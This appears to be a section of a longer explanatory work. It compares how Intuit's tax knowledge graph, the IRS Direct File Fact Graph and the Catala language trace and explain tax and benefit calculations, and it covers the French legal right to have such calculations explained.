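An American tax return involves far more calculations than most spreadsheets, and many of the people who sign one cannot follow them. Yu and colleagues count close to 800 federal forms, plus more from 45 states, and the rules change every year. Programmers traditionally wrote these rules as code that works through the return from top to bottom. Such code can produce the right refund, but it doesn't show the steps, and explaining them to each customer would cost too much. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and the IRS have both rebuilt the rules as dependency graphs. Intuit keeps its graph private, but the IRS published its own in 2025.

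### Tax forms built from patterns

Intuit builds its graph from general calculation patterns. ADD takes any number of inputs and returns their sum, and SUBTRACT returns the difference between two inputs. CALC covers more complicated functions, such as the formula for a tax credit. A tax expert reads an instruction on a form, chooses the pattern that fits, and binds its inputs and output to particular lines. The output of one calculation is often an input to another, so together the calculations form what Intuit calls the Calc Graph.

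Yu and colleagues use an example from Form 1040, the main individual tax return, with line numbers that match the 2019 form. The amounts below are invented.

| Line | Contents | Pattern | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Total tax | (calculated elsewhere) | 4,700 |
| 17 | Tax already withheld | CALC, from forms such as the W-2 | 5,000 |
| 18e | Refundable credits and other payments | ADD, lines 18a to 18d | 1,200 |
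| 19 | Total payments | ADD, lines 17 and 18e | 6,200 |
| 20 | Overpayment | SUBTRACT, line 16 from line 19 | 1,500 |

The explanation of line 20 starts with the subtraction. *Knowledge Graph Use Cases @ Intuit* (Yu, 2020), a set of slides for a Stanford class, gives the raw wording as "L20 is the result of SUBTRACT L16 from L19". If the user asks about line 19, the next step shows that it is the sum of lines 17 and 18e. In the invented case, payments were 6,200 (5,000 withheld and 1,200 in credits) and the tax was 4,700, so the taxpayer overpaid by 1,500. Line 17 traces back to the W-2, the form on which an employer reports an employee's wages and the tax withheld from them.

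The example leaves out a condition on the printed form: taxpayers do this subtraction only if line 19 is larger than line 16. Otherwise they owe money and report the amount on a different line. A complete graph has to include the comparison. The explanation has to include it too, because someone who expected a refund will want to know why line 20 is blank.

Intuit also builds part of the graph automatically. The software extracts a form's text from a PDF, identifies the tax terms in each instruction, finds a matching pattern and links it to the right lines. An instruction to add lines 17 and 18e becomes an ADD calculation with those two inputs. On Canadian income tax forms, this method worked for 5,496 of the 7,590 fields that had calculation instructions (72 percent). People had to handle the rest, and Intuit gives its experts tools for breaking very complicated calculations into smaller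 ones.

Yu and colleagues report that automation made building the Canadian graph seven times as fast as doing it by hand. Intuit's blog post (Yu, McCluskey and Mukherjee, *Intuit Tax Knowledge Engine*) gives the figure as "up to" seven times for some of the work. Neither account reports how many of the automatically built calculations were wrong. That number matters because the program calculates and explains from the same graph. If the software linked line 18d to the total instead of line 18e, the total would be wrong and the explanation would accurately describe the wrong calculation.

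### Why eligibility needs its own graph

A program needs both lines to add them, but it can sometimes decide an eligibility rule from one answer. Yu and colleagues give the example of a benefit for California residents older than 18. If the program already has an age of 17, the person does not qualify, and the program does not need to ask where they live.

Intuit therefore represents such rules in a separate structure, the completeness graph, which runs from a starting point through a series of conditions to a decision. The same rule can be written as a table with one row for each way of reaching a decision:

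| Older than 18? | California resident? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Does not qualify |
| Not needed | No | Does not qualify |
| Yes | Yes | Qualifies |

The Intuit patent *Systems and methods for analyzing and generating explanations for changes* (Wang, McCluskey and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program uses such tables. After each answer, the program crosses out the rows that no longer fit and chooses the next question from those that remain. One example is the test for whether a child counts as the taxpayer's dependent. If someone else can claim the taxpayer as a dependent, the taxpayer cannot claim any, so the program can skip the remaining questions on the topic.

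When several questions remain, the program can use statistics about other taxpayers to pick the one most likely to settle the matter. This changes the order of the questions but not the rules. But the patent also describes grouping questions that will probably get a "no" on one screen and asking the user to confirm that none apply. A user who confirms without reading can end up with the wrong tax, and a trace would show those answers as facts the user supplied.

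Skipping questions also limits the explanation, as it did in MYCIN. A 17-year-old in Oregon would learn that she is too young for the California benefit, but not that she would also fail the residence test.

Eligibility and arithmetic still depend on each other. Adjusted gross income (income after certain deductions) is used both to calculate the tax and to determine eligibility for some credits, so it appears in both graphs.

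Intuit's paper gives the age requirement in the California rule as "older than 18", but its blog post gives it as "18 or older". This doesn't affect the example of a 17-year-old, but an 18-year-old qualifies only under the blog post's version, and a trace would not show which version is right.

### Explain Why

The TurboTax feature built on the graph is called Explain Why. By 2020 it was part of a chat panel beside the tax return, where users could ask how the program had calculated their refund or the amount they owed.

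Wang and colleagues describe how such a program can word its explanations. It stores common tax rules, such as caps, exemptions and phase-outs (credits that shrink as income rises), as reusable functions. Each function has a short explanation attached, such as "value exceeds cap". The line that uses the function can have its own text with blanks for the amounts. The program combines these fragments into a sentence, which might tell users that they do not get the earned income credit, a credit for people with low earnings, because their income is above a certain limit. MYCIN also filled in templates attached to reusable building blocks. Intuit later used a language model to word explanations.

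### Why did my refund change?

TurboTax shows a running refund while the user is still entering information, so people see the figure go up and down and want to know why. The patent covers this question. Intuit applied for it in 2014 and received it in 2019. The method works as follows:

1. Save the user's data and calculate the whole graph.
2. After the user changes something, save the new data and calculate the graph again.
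3. Compare the two values of the result in question, such as the refund.
4. If they differ, work through both graphs and list the intermediate values that also differ.
5. Build an explanation from the text attached to those values.

Suppose the user adds a second W-2. The program can explain, in increasing detail, that the new form increased the tax, that it did so by raising gross income and then adjusted gross income, and that the higher tax reduced the refund.

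In one of the patent's examples, the user first enters three dependents and a W-2 for $45,000. A second version of the return has two dependents and an additional W-2 for $2,000. The refund falls by $300, which the program attributes to a $2,000 rise in W-2 income and a $100 drop in the earned income credit. The remaining $200 is presumably tax on the extra income, but the reader has to work that out.

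The explanation also does not separate the effects of the user's two changes. The earned income credit depends on both income and the number of children, so either change could have reduced it. A program could separate the effects by recalculating the return with only one change. The influence measure for business accounts works the same way. The patent mentions measures of how strongly one value affects another, but the details are in a separate application.

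The method can also explain why a result stayed the same. In another example, the user changes an investment loss from $5,000 to $10,000, and the refund remains $1,500. The program starts at the changed input and follows the arrows forward until it reaches a value that did not change. Adjusted gross income is one such value here, probably because of the limit on deductible losses, which the patent gives elsewhere as $3,000 a year for a couple filing together. The rent cap has the same effect on the benefit household's award.

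The patent also suggests looking for the unchanged value closest to the input, since that is where the change stopped. This works when a cap stops the change, but not when two changes cancel out. If one change raises a credit by $200 and another raises the tax by $200, many intermediate values will change, and the first unchanged one may be the refund itself. Explaining that case requires the list of changed values.

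According to the patent, a free edition of the software might provide few or none of these explanations, while more expensive editions provide more, and users could also pay a fee to unlock extra detail. One of the patent's legal claims covers linking the level of detail to the version of the product. The patent is not evidence that Intuit sold explanations this way.

### What Intuit's figures show

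Intuit has published two results from 2015, the first year of deployment. Support calls about W-2s, one of the most common reasons for calling, fell by 46 percent, and 77 percent of customers found Explain Why helpful. The paper bases the 77 percent on ratings from 16 million customers, but Yu's slides give 16 million as the number who used the feature, so the number who rated it could be much smaller. The feature covered only a limited set of tax topics at the time.

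None of Intuit's accounts describes a comparison group, so the fall in calls cannot be attributed to the explanations alone. The graph also let TurboTax skip unnecessary questions, which could also have reduced calls. Some customers may also have stopped calling because an explanation reassured them, whether or not they understood it. In Dhaliwal's experiment on financial analysis, the kind of explanation associated with high ratings differed from the kind associated with accurate judgments.

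Researchers could test whether Explain Why helps people find errors by entering the same W-2 twice. The explanation "Your refund fell because your income rose by $45,000" would correctly describe the calculation, and the test would show whether it leads people to notice that they have only one job.

### Direct File and the Fact Graph

For two decades the IRS left tax filing software to private companies. Thomas, Given and Zucker (2026), who worked on Direct File, trace this to 2002 in *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology*. That year the agency created the Free File Alliance, a partnership with tax companies, instead of building its own program. The companies therefore designed the software and did the legal analysis needed to turn tax law into questions. In August 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act directed the IRS to study a free public option, according to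 Economic Security Project's *The story of Direct File and tax access reform*.

The result was Direct File, a free website that guided people through their federal return with interview-style questions. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the IRS accepted 140,803 Direct File returns during a pilot in 12 states in early 2024. In 2025, about 30 million people in 25 states could use it, according to Brookings' *The battle over Direct File*.

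Direct File did its calculations with an engine called the Fact Graph. Chris Given began writing it in February 2022, according to alexthemark, in *direct file is open source*, a post by the former technical lead of the pilot. The graph grew from about 700 facts in November 2023 to 3,030 in the published code. A fact is a named value, which can be an amount, a number or a yes-or-no answer. A writable fact is an input that the taxpayer supplies or the program imports, and a derived fact has a rule. Unplanned Obsolescence's *XML is a Cheap DSL* (2026), a post by an engineer who leads a later IRS project built on the same engine, gives several examples from that project:

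| Fact | Kind | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total owed | Derived | Total tax − total payments |
| Total tax | Derived | Tax after non-refundable credits + other taxes |
| Tax after non-refundable credits | Derived | The greater of 0 and (tentative tax − non-refundable credits) |
| Estimated taxes paid | Writable | None; the taxpayer enters an amount |

Each rule refers to the facts it depends on, and these references are the arrows of the dependency graph. If a taxpayer has a tentative tax of 1,200 and non-refundable credits of 2,000, the third rule gives 0 instead of −800, because non-refundable credits can't reduce tax below zero. Refundable credits count as payments in the first rule, so they can produce a refund even if the tax is zero.

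The Fact Graph tutorial compares these rules to spreadsheet formulas. As a reader quotes it in the online discussion *IRS Direct File* (2025), line 12c of Form 1040 adds lines 12a and 12b, as an Excel cell would. Unlike a spreadsheet, the Fact Graph does not treat a missing answer as an ordinary blank cell.

### Reasoning with missing answers

The IRS's *Direct File* documentation, published with the code, describes the Fact Graph as designed to reason about incomplete information, such as a half-finished tax return. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with the earned income credit. To count for the credit, a child must have lived with the taxpayer and must pass an age test. A child passes the age test by being under 19, being under 24 and a full-time student, or being disabled.

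If a taxpayer enters a child aged 17, the child passes the age test whether or not she is a student, but the program still has to ask where she lived. If the taxpayer then corrects the child's birthday to make her 22, the program has to ask whether she is a student. The developers do not need to program this sequence of questions separately, because it follows from the rule and the answers so far.

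Intuit's completeness graph does the same job, but the Fact Graph uses one set of facts for both eligibility and arithmetic. Given describes the Fact Graph as a way to prove that the unasked questions could not have changed the tax. This proof usefully supplements an ordinary trace, which includes only the values that the program used. But it depends on the rules in the graph, so it does not cover any credit that the developers left out.

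In 2025 Thomas and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had worked on Direct File and other government software, and found that testers noticed mistakes on a screen more easily than missing screens or questions. Direct File's developers tested whole returns as well as single rules, and the published code contains 161 complete sample returns. Staff made about 60 of the first ones by hand and discovered in the process that the program could not handle names with accents, such as José.

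### Two ways to be 65

Tax law defines being 65 in more than one way. People 65 or older get a larger standard deduction, the fixed amount that most taxpayers subtract from their income, and for this purpose the law treats them as turning 65 on the day before their birthday. People without qualifying children lose the earned income credit at 65, but that rule uses the actual birthday.

Someone who turned 65 on January 1, 2025 therefore counted as 65 for the 2024 standard deduction and as 64 for the 2024 earned income credit. Both treatments help the taxpayer. For the credit's minimum age of 25, the program again counts people as reaching that age the day before their birthday.

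The Fact Graph keeps these rules apart by giving them separate facts. The description of the fact for the standard deduction cites an IRS publication on the January 1 exception and includes a warning to programmers not to use the fact for the earned income credit. A trace without that description would show the same person as 65 in one place and 64 in another with no explanation, and the taxpayer might reasonably report this as a bug.

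The trace also depends on which program is using the graph. In the IRS's Tax Withholding Estimator, which helps people decide how much tax to have taken out of their pay, whether the taxpayer is 65 or older is a writable fact that the user sets by answering yes or no. Tracing backward stops at that answer, whereas in Direct File it continues to the date of birth. Someone with a January 1 birthday who applies the wrong definition would give a wrong answer, and the trace would not show the error.

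### Can the Fact Graph explain a figure?

The Fact Graph makes backward tracing possible because every derived fact has a rule that names its inputs. Unplanned Obsolescence describes the ability to ask how the program calculated something as the most important benefit of this design. A conventional program discards the intermediate values, so its developers have to rerun it step by step to find out what happened.

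The post does not name a command that returns such an answer for a particular taxpayer, though, or describe what the answer would look like. The tools that it and the Direct File team describe show the rules instead of a worked calculation:

- A short script lets developers search for a fact by name, read its rule and list the facts that depend on it.
- A command in the Direct File code writes all the facts and their connections to a file that graph-drawing software can display. alexthemark admits that the full picture is "a little overwhelming", and another command draws only the main modules.
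- A page with every Direct File screen shows which tax tests each question affects. This answers the question "why does it ask for this?", like MYCIN's WHY command, though for tax experts and developers.

The published descriptions show an explanation that exists as data, which a program could turn into sentences for a taxpayer, as Explain Why does. The descriptions attached to facts add some reasons, but developers wrote them for each other.

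Thomas and colleagues propose a more complete viewer that would show one or two layers of the graph at a time and let users click for more, like the leveled diagrams that Hermans and colleagues made for spreadsheets. Users could load a sample taxpayer and attach notes about why the team had made a decision or whether lawyers had reviewed a rule. The Direct File team planned to assign engineers to improve its internal tools in the program's third year, but the program ended before then.

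### Who keeps the rules up to date?

Direct File ended in 2025, after two filing seasons. The code remains public, and its questions and logic reflect the law for the 2024 tax year. Without updates, it will produce accurate traces of out-of-date rules. For example, it lacks the deduction for tips that Congress introduced in 2025.

The Fact Graph is still in use. The IRS's Tax Withholding Estimator runs on it, and in March 2026 the IRS announced a new version of the estimator that covers the new rules on tips and overtime (IRS, *Updated Tax Withholding Estimator*, 2026). The estimator's code is open source, and according to Unplanned Obsolescence, it is the first IRS project of its kind to accept contributions from the public. But the estimator does not prepare tax returns, so maintaining it does not keep all of Direct File's rules current.

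Volunteers have tried to fill this gap. *Maintaining Direct File's Fact Graph* (2025), the introduction to a copy of the code from June 2025, set the goal of keeping the existing rules accurate through the 2025 tax year. The project had no budget and did not plan to maintain the website. Its founders described updating the rules for changes to the law and forms as the first step, which must be repeated every year. In May 2026 Thomas and colleagues wrote that several successor projects inside and outside the IRS were still developing the underlying ideas.

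Published code may also leave out the discussion that led to a change. According to the documentation of openfiletax's *Fact Graph*, a copy of the IRS engine, developers work in a private repository and publish changes once someone has approved them.

### A private graph and a public one

Intuit and the IRS made different parts of their systems available to taxpayers.

| | Intuit's Tax Knowledge Graph | IRS Fact Graph |
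|---|---|---|
| Who interpreted the law | Intuit's tax experts | IRS staff, with the agency's lawyers |
| Who can read the rules | Intuit | Anyone |
| What users can see | Explanations of their own figures | The rules, as code |
| Who can correct a rule | Intuit | The IRS in its own version, anyone in a copy |

A TurboTax customer can follow a calculation without technical knowledge, but sees only what Intuit chooses to show. Outsiders cannot search the graph for errors that affect other people, or find out how Intuit interpreted an unclear rule. They can enter test cases and compare the results with the official forms, but this covers only the situations they think of.

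An accountant can look up the Fact Graph's rule for whether a filer counts as 65 and check it against IRS publications. This also helps address a concern some people raised about Direct File, that the agency that collects the tax should not also calculate it. Anyone who suspects that the program favors the government can look for the rule that does so. The check is incomplete because the IRS removed or rewrote some of the code before releasing it, for example to protect taxpayer data.

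Reading 3,030 facts also takes time and skill. Thomas and colleagues found that even many tax and benefit experts working on government software had not tried to work directly with its rules, because the tools for this were missing or impractical. Most taxpayers would probably depend on someone else to read the code, such as an accountant, a journalist or a rival software company. The volunteers suggest that others could use the public rules to build a tool that checks whether tax software found every credit a person could claim.

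A taxpayer can object to a result from either system. A TurboTax customer can report a suspected error to Intuit or prepare the return another way. Someone who finds an error in the Fact Graph can point to the exact rule and show others why it is wrong, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss, but the IRS still decides whether to change its own version. Neither graph has the force of law, and disputes about how much tax a person owes go to the IRS and, if necessary, to the courts.

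To win such a dispute, the taxpayer needs the legal source of the rule. The Fact Graph records sources only as free text in the descriptions, and not every fact has a description. The description for refundable credits lists the corresponding lines of the tax forms, and the one for being 65 cites an IRS publication, which is the agency's summary of the law. The example rule for the total owed has no description. Someone checking whether a rule follows the statute has to find the relevant section themselves and compare the two.

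## Catala: tying each step of a benefit calculation to the law

Comparing a program's rules with the statute is hard partly because a statute usually gives a general rule first and changes it later, sometimes many articles away. No single passage then contains the formula that the program needs, whereas a tax form prints the instruction for each line next to that line.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) illustrate this in *Catala* with Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit on the sale of a home from income tax.

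| Paragraph | Effect |
|---|---|
| (a) | Exempts the profit if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the past five years |
| (b)(1) | Limits the exemption to $250,000 |
| (b)(2)(A) | Replaces $250,000 with $500,000 for couples who file jointly and meet three conditions |
| (b)(2)(B) | Gives other joint filers the sum of the limits they would have had if unmarried |
| (b)(3) | Cancels the exemption if the seller used it for another sale in the previous two years |
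| (b)(4) | Raises the limit to $500,000 for some widows and widowers who sell within two years of the death |

On a profit of $400,000, a single seller pays tax on $150,000, and a couple who meet the conditions in (b)(2)(A) pay none. Paragraph (a) alone would make the whole profit tax-free for the single seller too.

A programmer could combine all six paragraphs into one long formula. The formula's trace could be correct in every case, but no part of the formula would match a particular paragraph. A taxpayer could not easily check the trace against the law, and if Congress amended one paragraph, a programmer would have to work out which parts of the formula to change.

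### Code beside the legal text

Catala is a programming language for tax and benefit law, developed mainly at Inria, the French computer science institute, with the help of lawyers. The programmer copies a paragraph of the law into the file and writes the code for that paragraph directly below it, an approach called literate programming. A lawyer and a programmer usually work through the text together. According to the developers' introduction to the language, lawyers should decide what the program does, while the programmer keeps the code clear and fits it into the agency's computer system.

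Writing the code for paragraph (a) of Section 121 requires decisions that a reader might overlook. The code treats "two years" as 730 days because a regulation counts a year as 365 days for this purpose. It stores the seller's periods of ownership and residence in separate lists because the two do not have to overlap. Someone tracing the exemption can then see both decisions.

The compiler, which turns Catala code into an executable program, uses the dependency graph to put the definitions in a workable order. If a calculation needs an amount that nobody has supplied or defined, the program stops, whereas OpenFisca fills in a default value. Yes-or-no conditions, however, are false unless a rule makes them true.

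Catala also rejects circular definitions. Merigoux and colleagues had never found one in the law, but the American deduction for health insurance premiums is circular, because it depends on a tax credit that depends on the deduction. A Catala programmer would have to solve the equation beforehand or repeat the calculation a fixed number of times, and the code would no longer follow the wording of the law.

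### A rule with exceptions

Catala handles exceptions with default logic, a form of reasoning in which a general conclusion holds unless an exception applies. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, give a simple example. Households pay 20 percent of their income in tax, but those with an income of $10,000 or less pay 10 percent. In Catala's internal notation, the rate is

⟨ ⟨ income ≤ 10,000 :- 10% ⟩ | true :- 20% ⟩

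The exception, in its own brackets, is to the left of the bar and the general rule is to the right. Each has a condition followed by a value, and "true" means that the general rule has no condition of its own. The program finds the rate as follows:

1. Check every exception.
2. If exactly one applies, use its value and ignore the general rule.
3. If none applies, use the general rule, provided that its own condition holds.
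4. If two or more apply, stop and report a conflict.

Now suppose the law adds a second exception, a rate of 15 percent for households with three or more children, and does not specify which exception takes priority.

| Income | Children | Exceptions that apply | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2 | None | 20% | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 | Large household | 15% | $7,500 |
| $9,000 | 2 | Low income | 10% | $900 |
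| $9,000 | 3 | Both | Conflict | None |

For the last household, a conventional program might apply whichever exception the programmer had put first. The tax would be $900 or $1,350, and the trace would look normal either way. Catala instead stops and shows where both definitions are in the code, even if both exceptions give the same rate.

Someone then has to decide what the law means. If the lawyer concludes that the low-income rate takes priority, the programmer marks it as an exception to the large-household rate:

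⟨ ⟨ ⟨ income ≤ 10,000 :- 10% ⟩ | children ≥ 3 :- 15% ⟩ | true :- 20% ⟩

The program now checks the low-income rule first and gives the last household a rate of 10 percent. In Section 121, the $500,000 limit is likewise an exception to the $250,000 limit. If the programmer forgot to mark it as one, the program would stop at the first couple who qualified, because both limits would apply.

CUTECat, a tool by Goutagny and colleagues, can find conflicts in a Catala program before they affect a real household. It runs the program on one invented case and records which conditions held. It then reverses one of those conditions and uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to find a case that fits. Starting with an income of $50,000 and two children, it would eventually reach a low-income household with three children. For the French housing benefit,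 it generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time. These tests can reveal conflicts, gaps and crashes, but a misreading of the law usually produces an ordinary-looking result, so lawyers still have to compare the results with the text of the law.

### From a log to an explanation

When a programmer runs a test case, Catala can log each definition it applies, with its position in the code and in the legal text. For the household with an income of $9,000 and two children, the log would lead from the tax of $900 to the rate of 10 percent, and from there to the article that sets the low-income rate. It would not justify the rate, but the reader would know which provision to look up. Merigoux and colleagues expected that developers could easily extend the log into a full explanation for citizens.

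The catala-explain module is an attempt to do this. According to Catala's instructions for the module, it works with a web form:

1. The user fills in the form, and the program calculates the result and records a trace.
2. The module receives the trace, the user's answers and a description of the form, which supplies readable labels for the answers.
3. The developer chooses which result to explain.
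4. The module writes the explanation as a Word document, with links to the definitions in the source code.

Because the code is next to the law, a person who follows a link should also find the relevant legal text. A caseworker could attach the document to a decision letter, which would help the agency meet its legal duty to explain the decision.

A log of the definitions that applied does not fully explain why others did not. A household taxed at 20 percent would see the general rule, but not the reduced rates or the conditions it failed to meet. Catala's compiler has a command that prints all the exceptions to a given definition, but the manual describes it as a debugging aid, and the output shows the rules without any household's figures. A program could combine the log with the list of exceptions to explain that the rate is 20 percent because the income is above $10,000 and there are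 fewer than three children.

The explanation module is much less mature than the language. The module is at version 0.2.5, and its public repository, CatalaLang's *catala-explain* (2023), last received new code in January 2024. The language has reached version 1.1.0, and Catala's developers provide an editor extension, a formatting tool and a formal proof that covers part of the compiler. The compiler now has its own option for writing a trace as readable text or as JSON, which other programs can process, so developers could build a new explanation tool on this output.

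No agency is known to pay benefits or collect taxes with Catala yet. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports two proofs of concept, one with CNAF, the French family benefits fund, and one with DGFiP, the tax administration.

### The missing exception in family benefits

To test the language on a real scheme, Merigoux and colleagues wrote the whole French family benefits calculation in Catala. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law, and the compiled version calculates a family's benefit in half a millisecond.

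They compared its results with those of the government's online simulator and found no differences. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they also read the code behind it, which is part of OpenFisca. That code left out an exception in article L755-12, under which the income cap on family benefits does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The OpenFisca project corrected the mistake after they reported it.

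The researchers' test cases presumably did not include a one-child family overseas with a high income. A trace for such a family would not have revealed the mistake either. It would have shown the family's income, the cap and the correct arithmetic, with no sign that the cap should not apply.

### Rebuilding the French housing benefit

The researchers then took on a larger scheme, French housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year, according to *Règles, calcul et politique*, the slides for a talk on the project (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022). There are six ways of calculating the benefit, four formulas and many special cases. The researchers wanted to compare CNAF's software with the law. CNAF had published code for its main system, CRISTAL, which dates from about 1997, but the researchers found it unreadable. A newer part of the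 calculation used a commercial product whose code was not public.

They therefore wrote their own version from the legal texts. They collected 106 pages of laws and regulations and wrote 7,000 lines of code, which together filled a 285-page document. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing code together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. In total, this was between one and a half and two months of work for one person, which is little work for a scheme of this size. They also interviewed ten people in the ministries responsible for the rules.

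*Rules, Computation and Politics*, the resulting article, identifies three kinds of choice that developers make unnoticed when they translate law into code: imprecision, simplification and invisibilization, meaning that something disappears from view. The slides give three examples of choices that showed up in the application forms:

- The form asks for the date on which a child was conceived, which is medical information, probably because this makes the calculation easier.
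- It simplifies the applicant's family situation in a way that could confuse people.
- In a borderline case between two types of housing benefit, the outcome favors the applicant, possibly without anyone having noticed.

All three affect the inputs or the choice of calculation, where a trace is least helpful. A trace would show the date of conception as a fact the applicant supplied, but not that the question was included for a programmer's convenience.

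The legal texts contained errors too. One order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another omitted a table of parameters. The government corrected the problems in July 2022 after they were reported. A program that followed the published text would have used a figure almost eight times the correct one, even though its trace cited the law correctly. The researchers concluded that such errors are a normal part of writing regulations, so a link to the legal source does not guarantee that the source contains the intended rule.

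The interviews showed that the software also influences the law. Civil engineers at the housing ministry, not lawyers, write the calculation rules, and if CNAF objects that its system cannot carry out a rule, the ministry rewrites the rule. The ministries that supervise CNAF cannot see its code and lack the expertise to inspect it. A rule may therefore exist because of a limitation in an old computer system, and neither the statute nor the code is likely to mention this.

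### A trace explains one reading of the law

A trace explains how the programmer and the lawyer read the law, even when the program follows the law closely. Suppose they decide that the low-income rate takes priority over the large-household rate. The trace for a household with three children and an income of $9,000 will show a rate of 10 percent and cite the correct article, but a court could still decide that the large-household rate of 15 percent should apply. The decision is visible in the Catala code, which has to mark one rule as an exception to the other, but someone reading only the trace may not realize that there was a choice.

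Putting the code beside the law makes it easier for a lawyer to check how the law was interpreted, but does not guarantee that the lawyer will find mistakes. Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 graduate law students who had no programming experience. The students heard an introduction, read the code for the first paragraph of Section 121 and then questioned the researchers for 15 minutes. The researchers had planted an error in the code by replacing a "less than or equal" sign with "greater than or equal".

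At the end, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging after a two-hour session, but the other five had approved code with a mistake in it. The students were French and did not know American tax law, so specialists would probably do better.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Mlang, a tool for running the French tax administration's income tax code, passed all 476 usable tests that the administration's lawyers had written for 2018. Such tests are more independent than a comparison with another program, which may contain the same misreading of the law. Comparing programs can still help with checking. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares several translations of the same law into code, finds where their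 logic differs, and generates borderline cases on which they disagree. None of the translations has to be correct, and a lawyer can consider a specific case instead of reading several programs.

Catala works best for rules that leave little to judgment, and its developers advise caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) applies it to a Dutch insolvency rule for undoing certain transactions by a debtor. Researchers wrote the structure of the rule in Catala by hand, and a language model supplies the inputs, which involve legal judgment. In such a system, the Catala trace ends at the model's answers, so these judgments, the most disputed part of the decision, need a separate explanation.

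### Finding every condition that failed

A person who has been refused something usually wants to know which conditions they did not meet. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for these unmet conditions. It advises police agencies on whether European law allows them to process or share personal data. So far, its developers have only run proof-of-concept tests.

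The system represents each legal article with two rules. One determines whether the article applies to the situation, and the other whether the situation complies with it. Further rules establish which articles override others. For example, Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive allows an agency to process sensitive data, such as health records, only if this is strictly necessary, there are safeguards for the person concerned, and at least one of three conditions holds: a law authorizes it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has made the data public.

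If an article applies but the situation does not comply with any rule, the system turns each applicable rule into a decision tree, with one condition at each branching point. When two conditions are joined by "and", the second comes after a "yes" to the first, and when they are joined by "or", it comes after a "no", because a "yes" is already enough. The system follows the tree until it reaches an outcome.

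The simplest search stops at the first failure. Suppose an officer wants to share a suspect's health records, with safeguards in place, but has neither stated that sharing them is necessary nor given any of the three grounds. The search reports only that the statement of necessity is missing. After the officer adds it, a second search finds that the grounds are missing too. MYCIN's answers to "why not?" had the same weakness.

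Stopping early also makes it hard to tell which rule came closest to being satisfied. Suppose two rules have ten conditions each, and one fails only the second condition while the other fails the last three. Ranking them by how far the search got would put the rule with three unmet conditions ahead of the rule with one.

The fuller search therefore continues after a failure:

1. Find the first unmet condition and record it.
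2. Remove it from the rule, along with any later conditions that depend on it.
3. Build a new tree from what remains, and repeat until the situation satisfies the shortened rule.

The second step avoids pointless questions. For example, if the user does not belong to a police agency, the system should not ask whether that agency has jurisdiction. The system ends with a list of all unmet conditions and can ask about them together. Some may be unmet only because the user left out a fact, so the list does not show that the request is unlawful.

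This search could also help benefit claimants, who would want to know every test they failed before reapplying. But as Bouche-Pillon and colleagues describe it, the system searches only when it cannot reach a decision. They also add an implicit rule to Article 10 that processing sensitive data is forbidden unless the article permits it. Under that rule, the decision on the officer's request is "prohibited", and the system cites the prohibition without looking for the unmet conditions. Refusing a benefit claim is also a decision, so an agency using the method would need to run the search on refusals too.

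## The right to an explanation of a benefit calculation in French and European law

French law gives people a right to most of the information in a trace, whether or not the agency uses a language like Catala. The right comes from article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, added by the Law for a Digital Republic of October 2016. It applies when an agency makes a decision about a particular person "on the basis of algorithmic processing". The agency must mention the processing in the decision and, if the person asks, disclose the rules that define the processing and the main features of how it applied them.

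Ordinary benefit software counts as algorithmic processing. The Defender of Rights, an independent French authority that protects people in their dealings with public services, defines an algorithm broadly enough in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) to include even a spreadsheet that works out entitlement from set criteria. The code also counts social security bodies as agencies (vLex, *Article L100-3, Code des relations entre le public et l'administration*), so the duty to explain extends to the family benefits offices.

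### What the agency has to disclose

*Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (Journal officiel, 2017) lists four items that the agency must provide on request. Each corresponds to a part of the dependency graph. The last column gives each item for the invented household that receives 400.

| Item in the decree | Part of the graph | For the household |
|---|---|---|
| How far, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision | Which values the software computed and which a person decided | The software computed everything from income to the award |
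| The data processed and their sources | Inputs and their provenance | Wages of 1,800 from the employer, rent of 700 from the application form |
| The parameters, and any weights, applied to the person's situation | Parameters | Basic threshold 1,000, addition of 250 per child, rent cap 600, withdrawal rate 0.4 |
| The operations carried out | Rules | The six formulas |

The list leaves out derived values, such as the excess of 500 and the reduction of 200. Claimants who receive all four items can calculate these values, but those who can do so easily probably need the explanation least. Only the third item has to relate to the person's situation, so an agency could arguably describe the operations in general terms without showing the subtraction that produced 400. However, the decree requires an "intelligible form", and a claimant could cite this requirement to ask for the worked figures.

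The decree also does not require the agency to name the legal source of each rule, so a claimant can learn that the rent cap is 600 without learning which regulation set it. The decree does not cover conditions that the software never checked, either.

The notice in the decision must state the purpose of the processing, mention the right to ask for the rules, and explain how to ask and how to appeal. *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, on the government's open-data site data.gouv.fr, offers agencies a template with a blank for the purpose, such as calculating the tax owed.

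### Asking for the calculation

Suppose the household's award falls from 440 to 400 and nobody writes to explain why. Changer de Cap's *Vous voulez savoir quel calcul a motivé une décision de la CAF*, a fact sheet from a collective that supports claimants, sets out the first steps:

1. Identify the decision. No letter is necessary, because each monthly payment counts as one.
2. Write to the director of the local family benefits office, preferably by registered mail, citing the article and copying out the four items.
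3. Wait one month. If the office has not replied by then, its silence counts as a refusal.
4. Within two months of the refusal, take the matter to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents.

CADA can only give an opinion. If the office ignores it, the household has to go to an administrative court to find out why it lost €40 a month.

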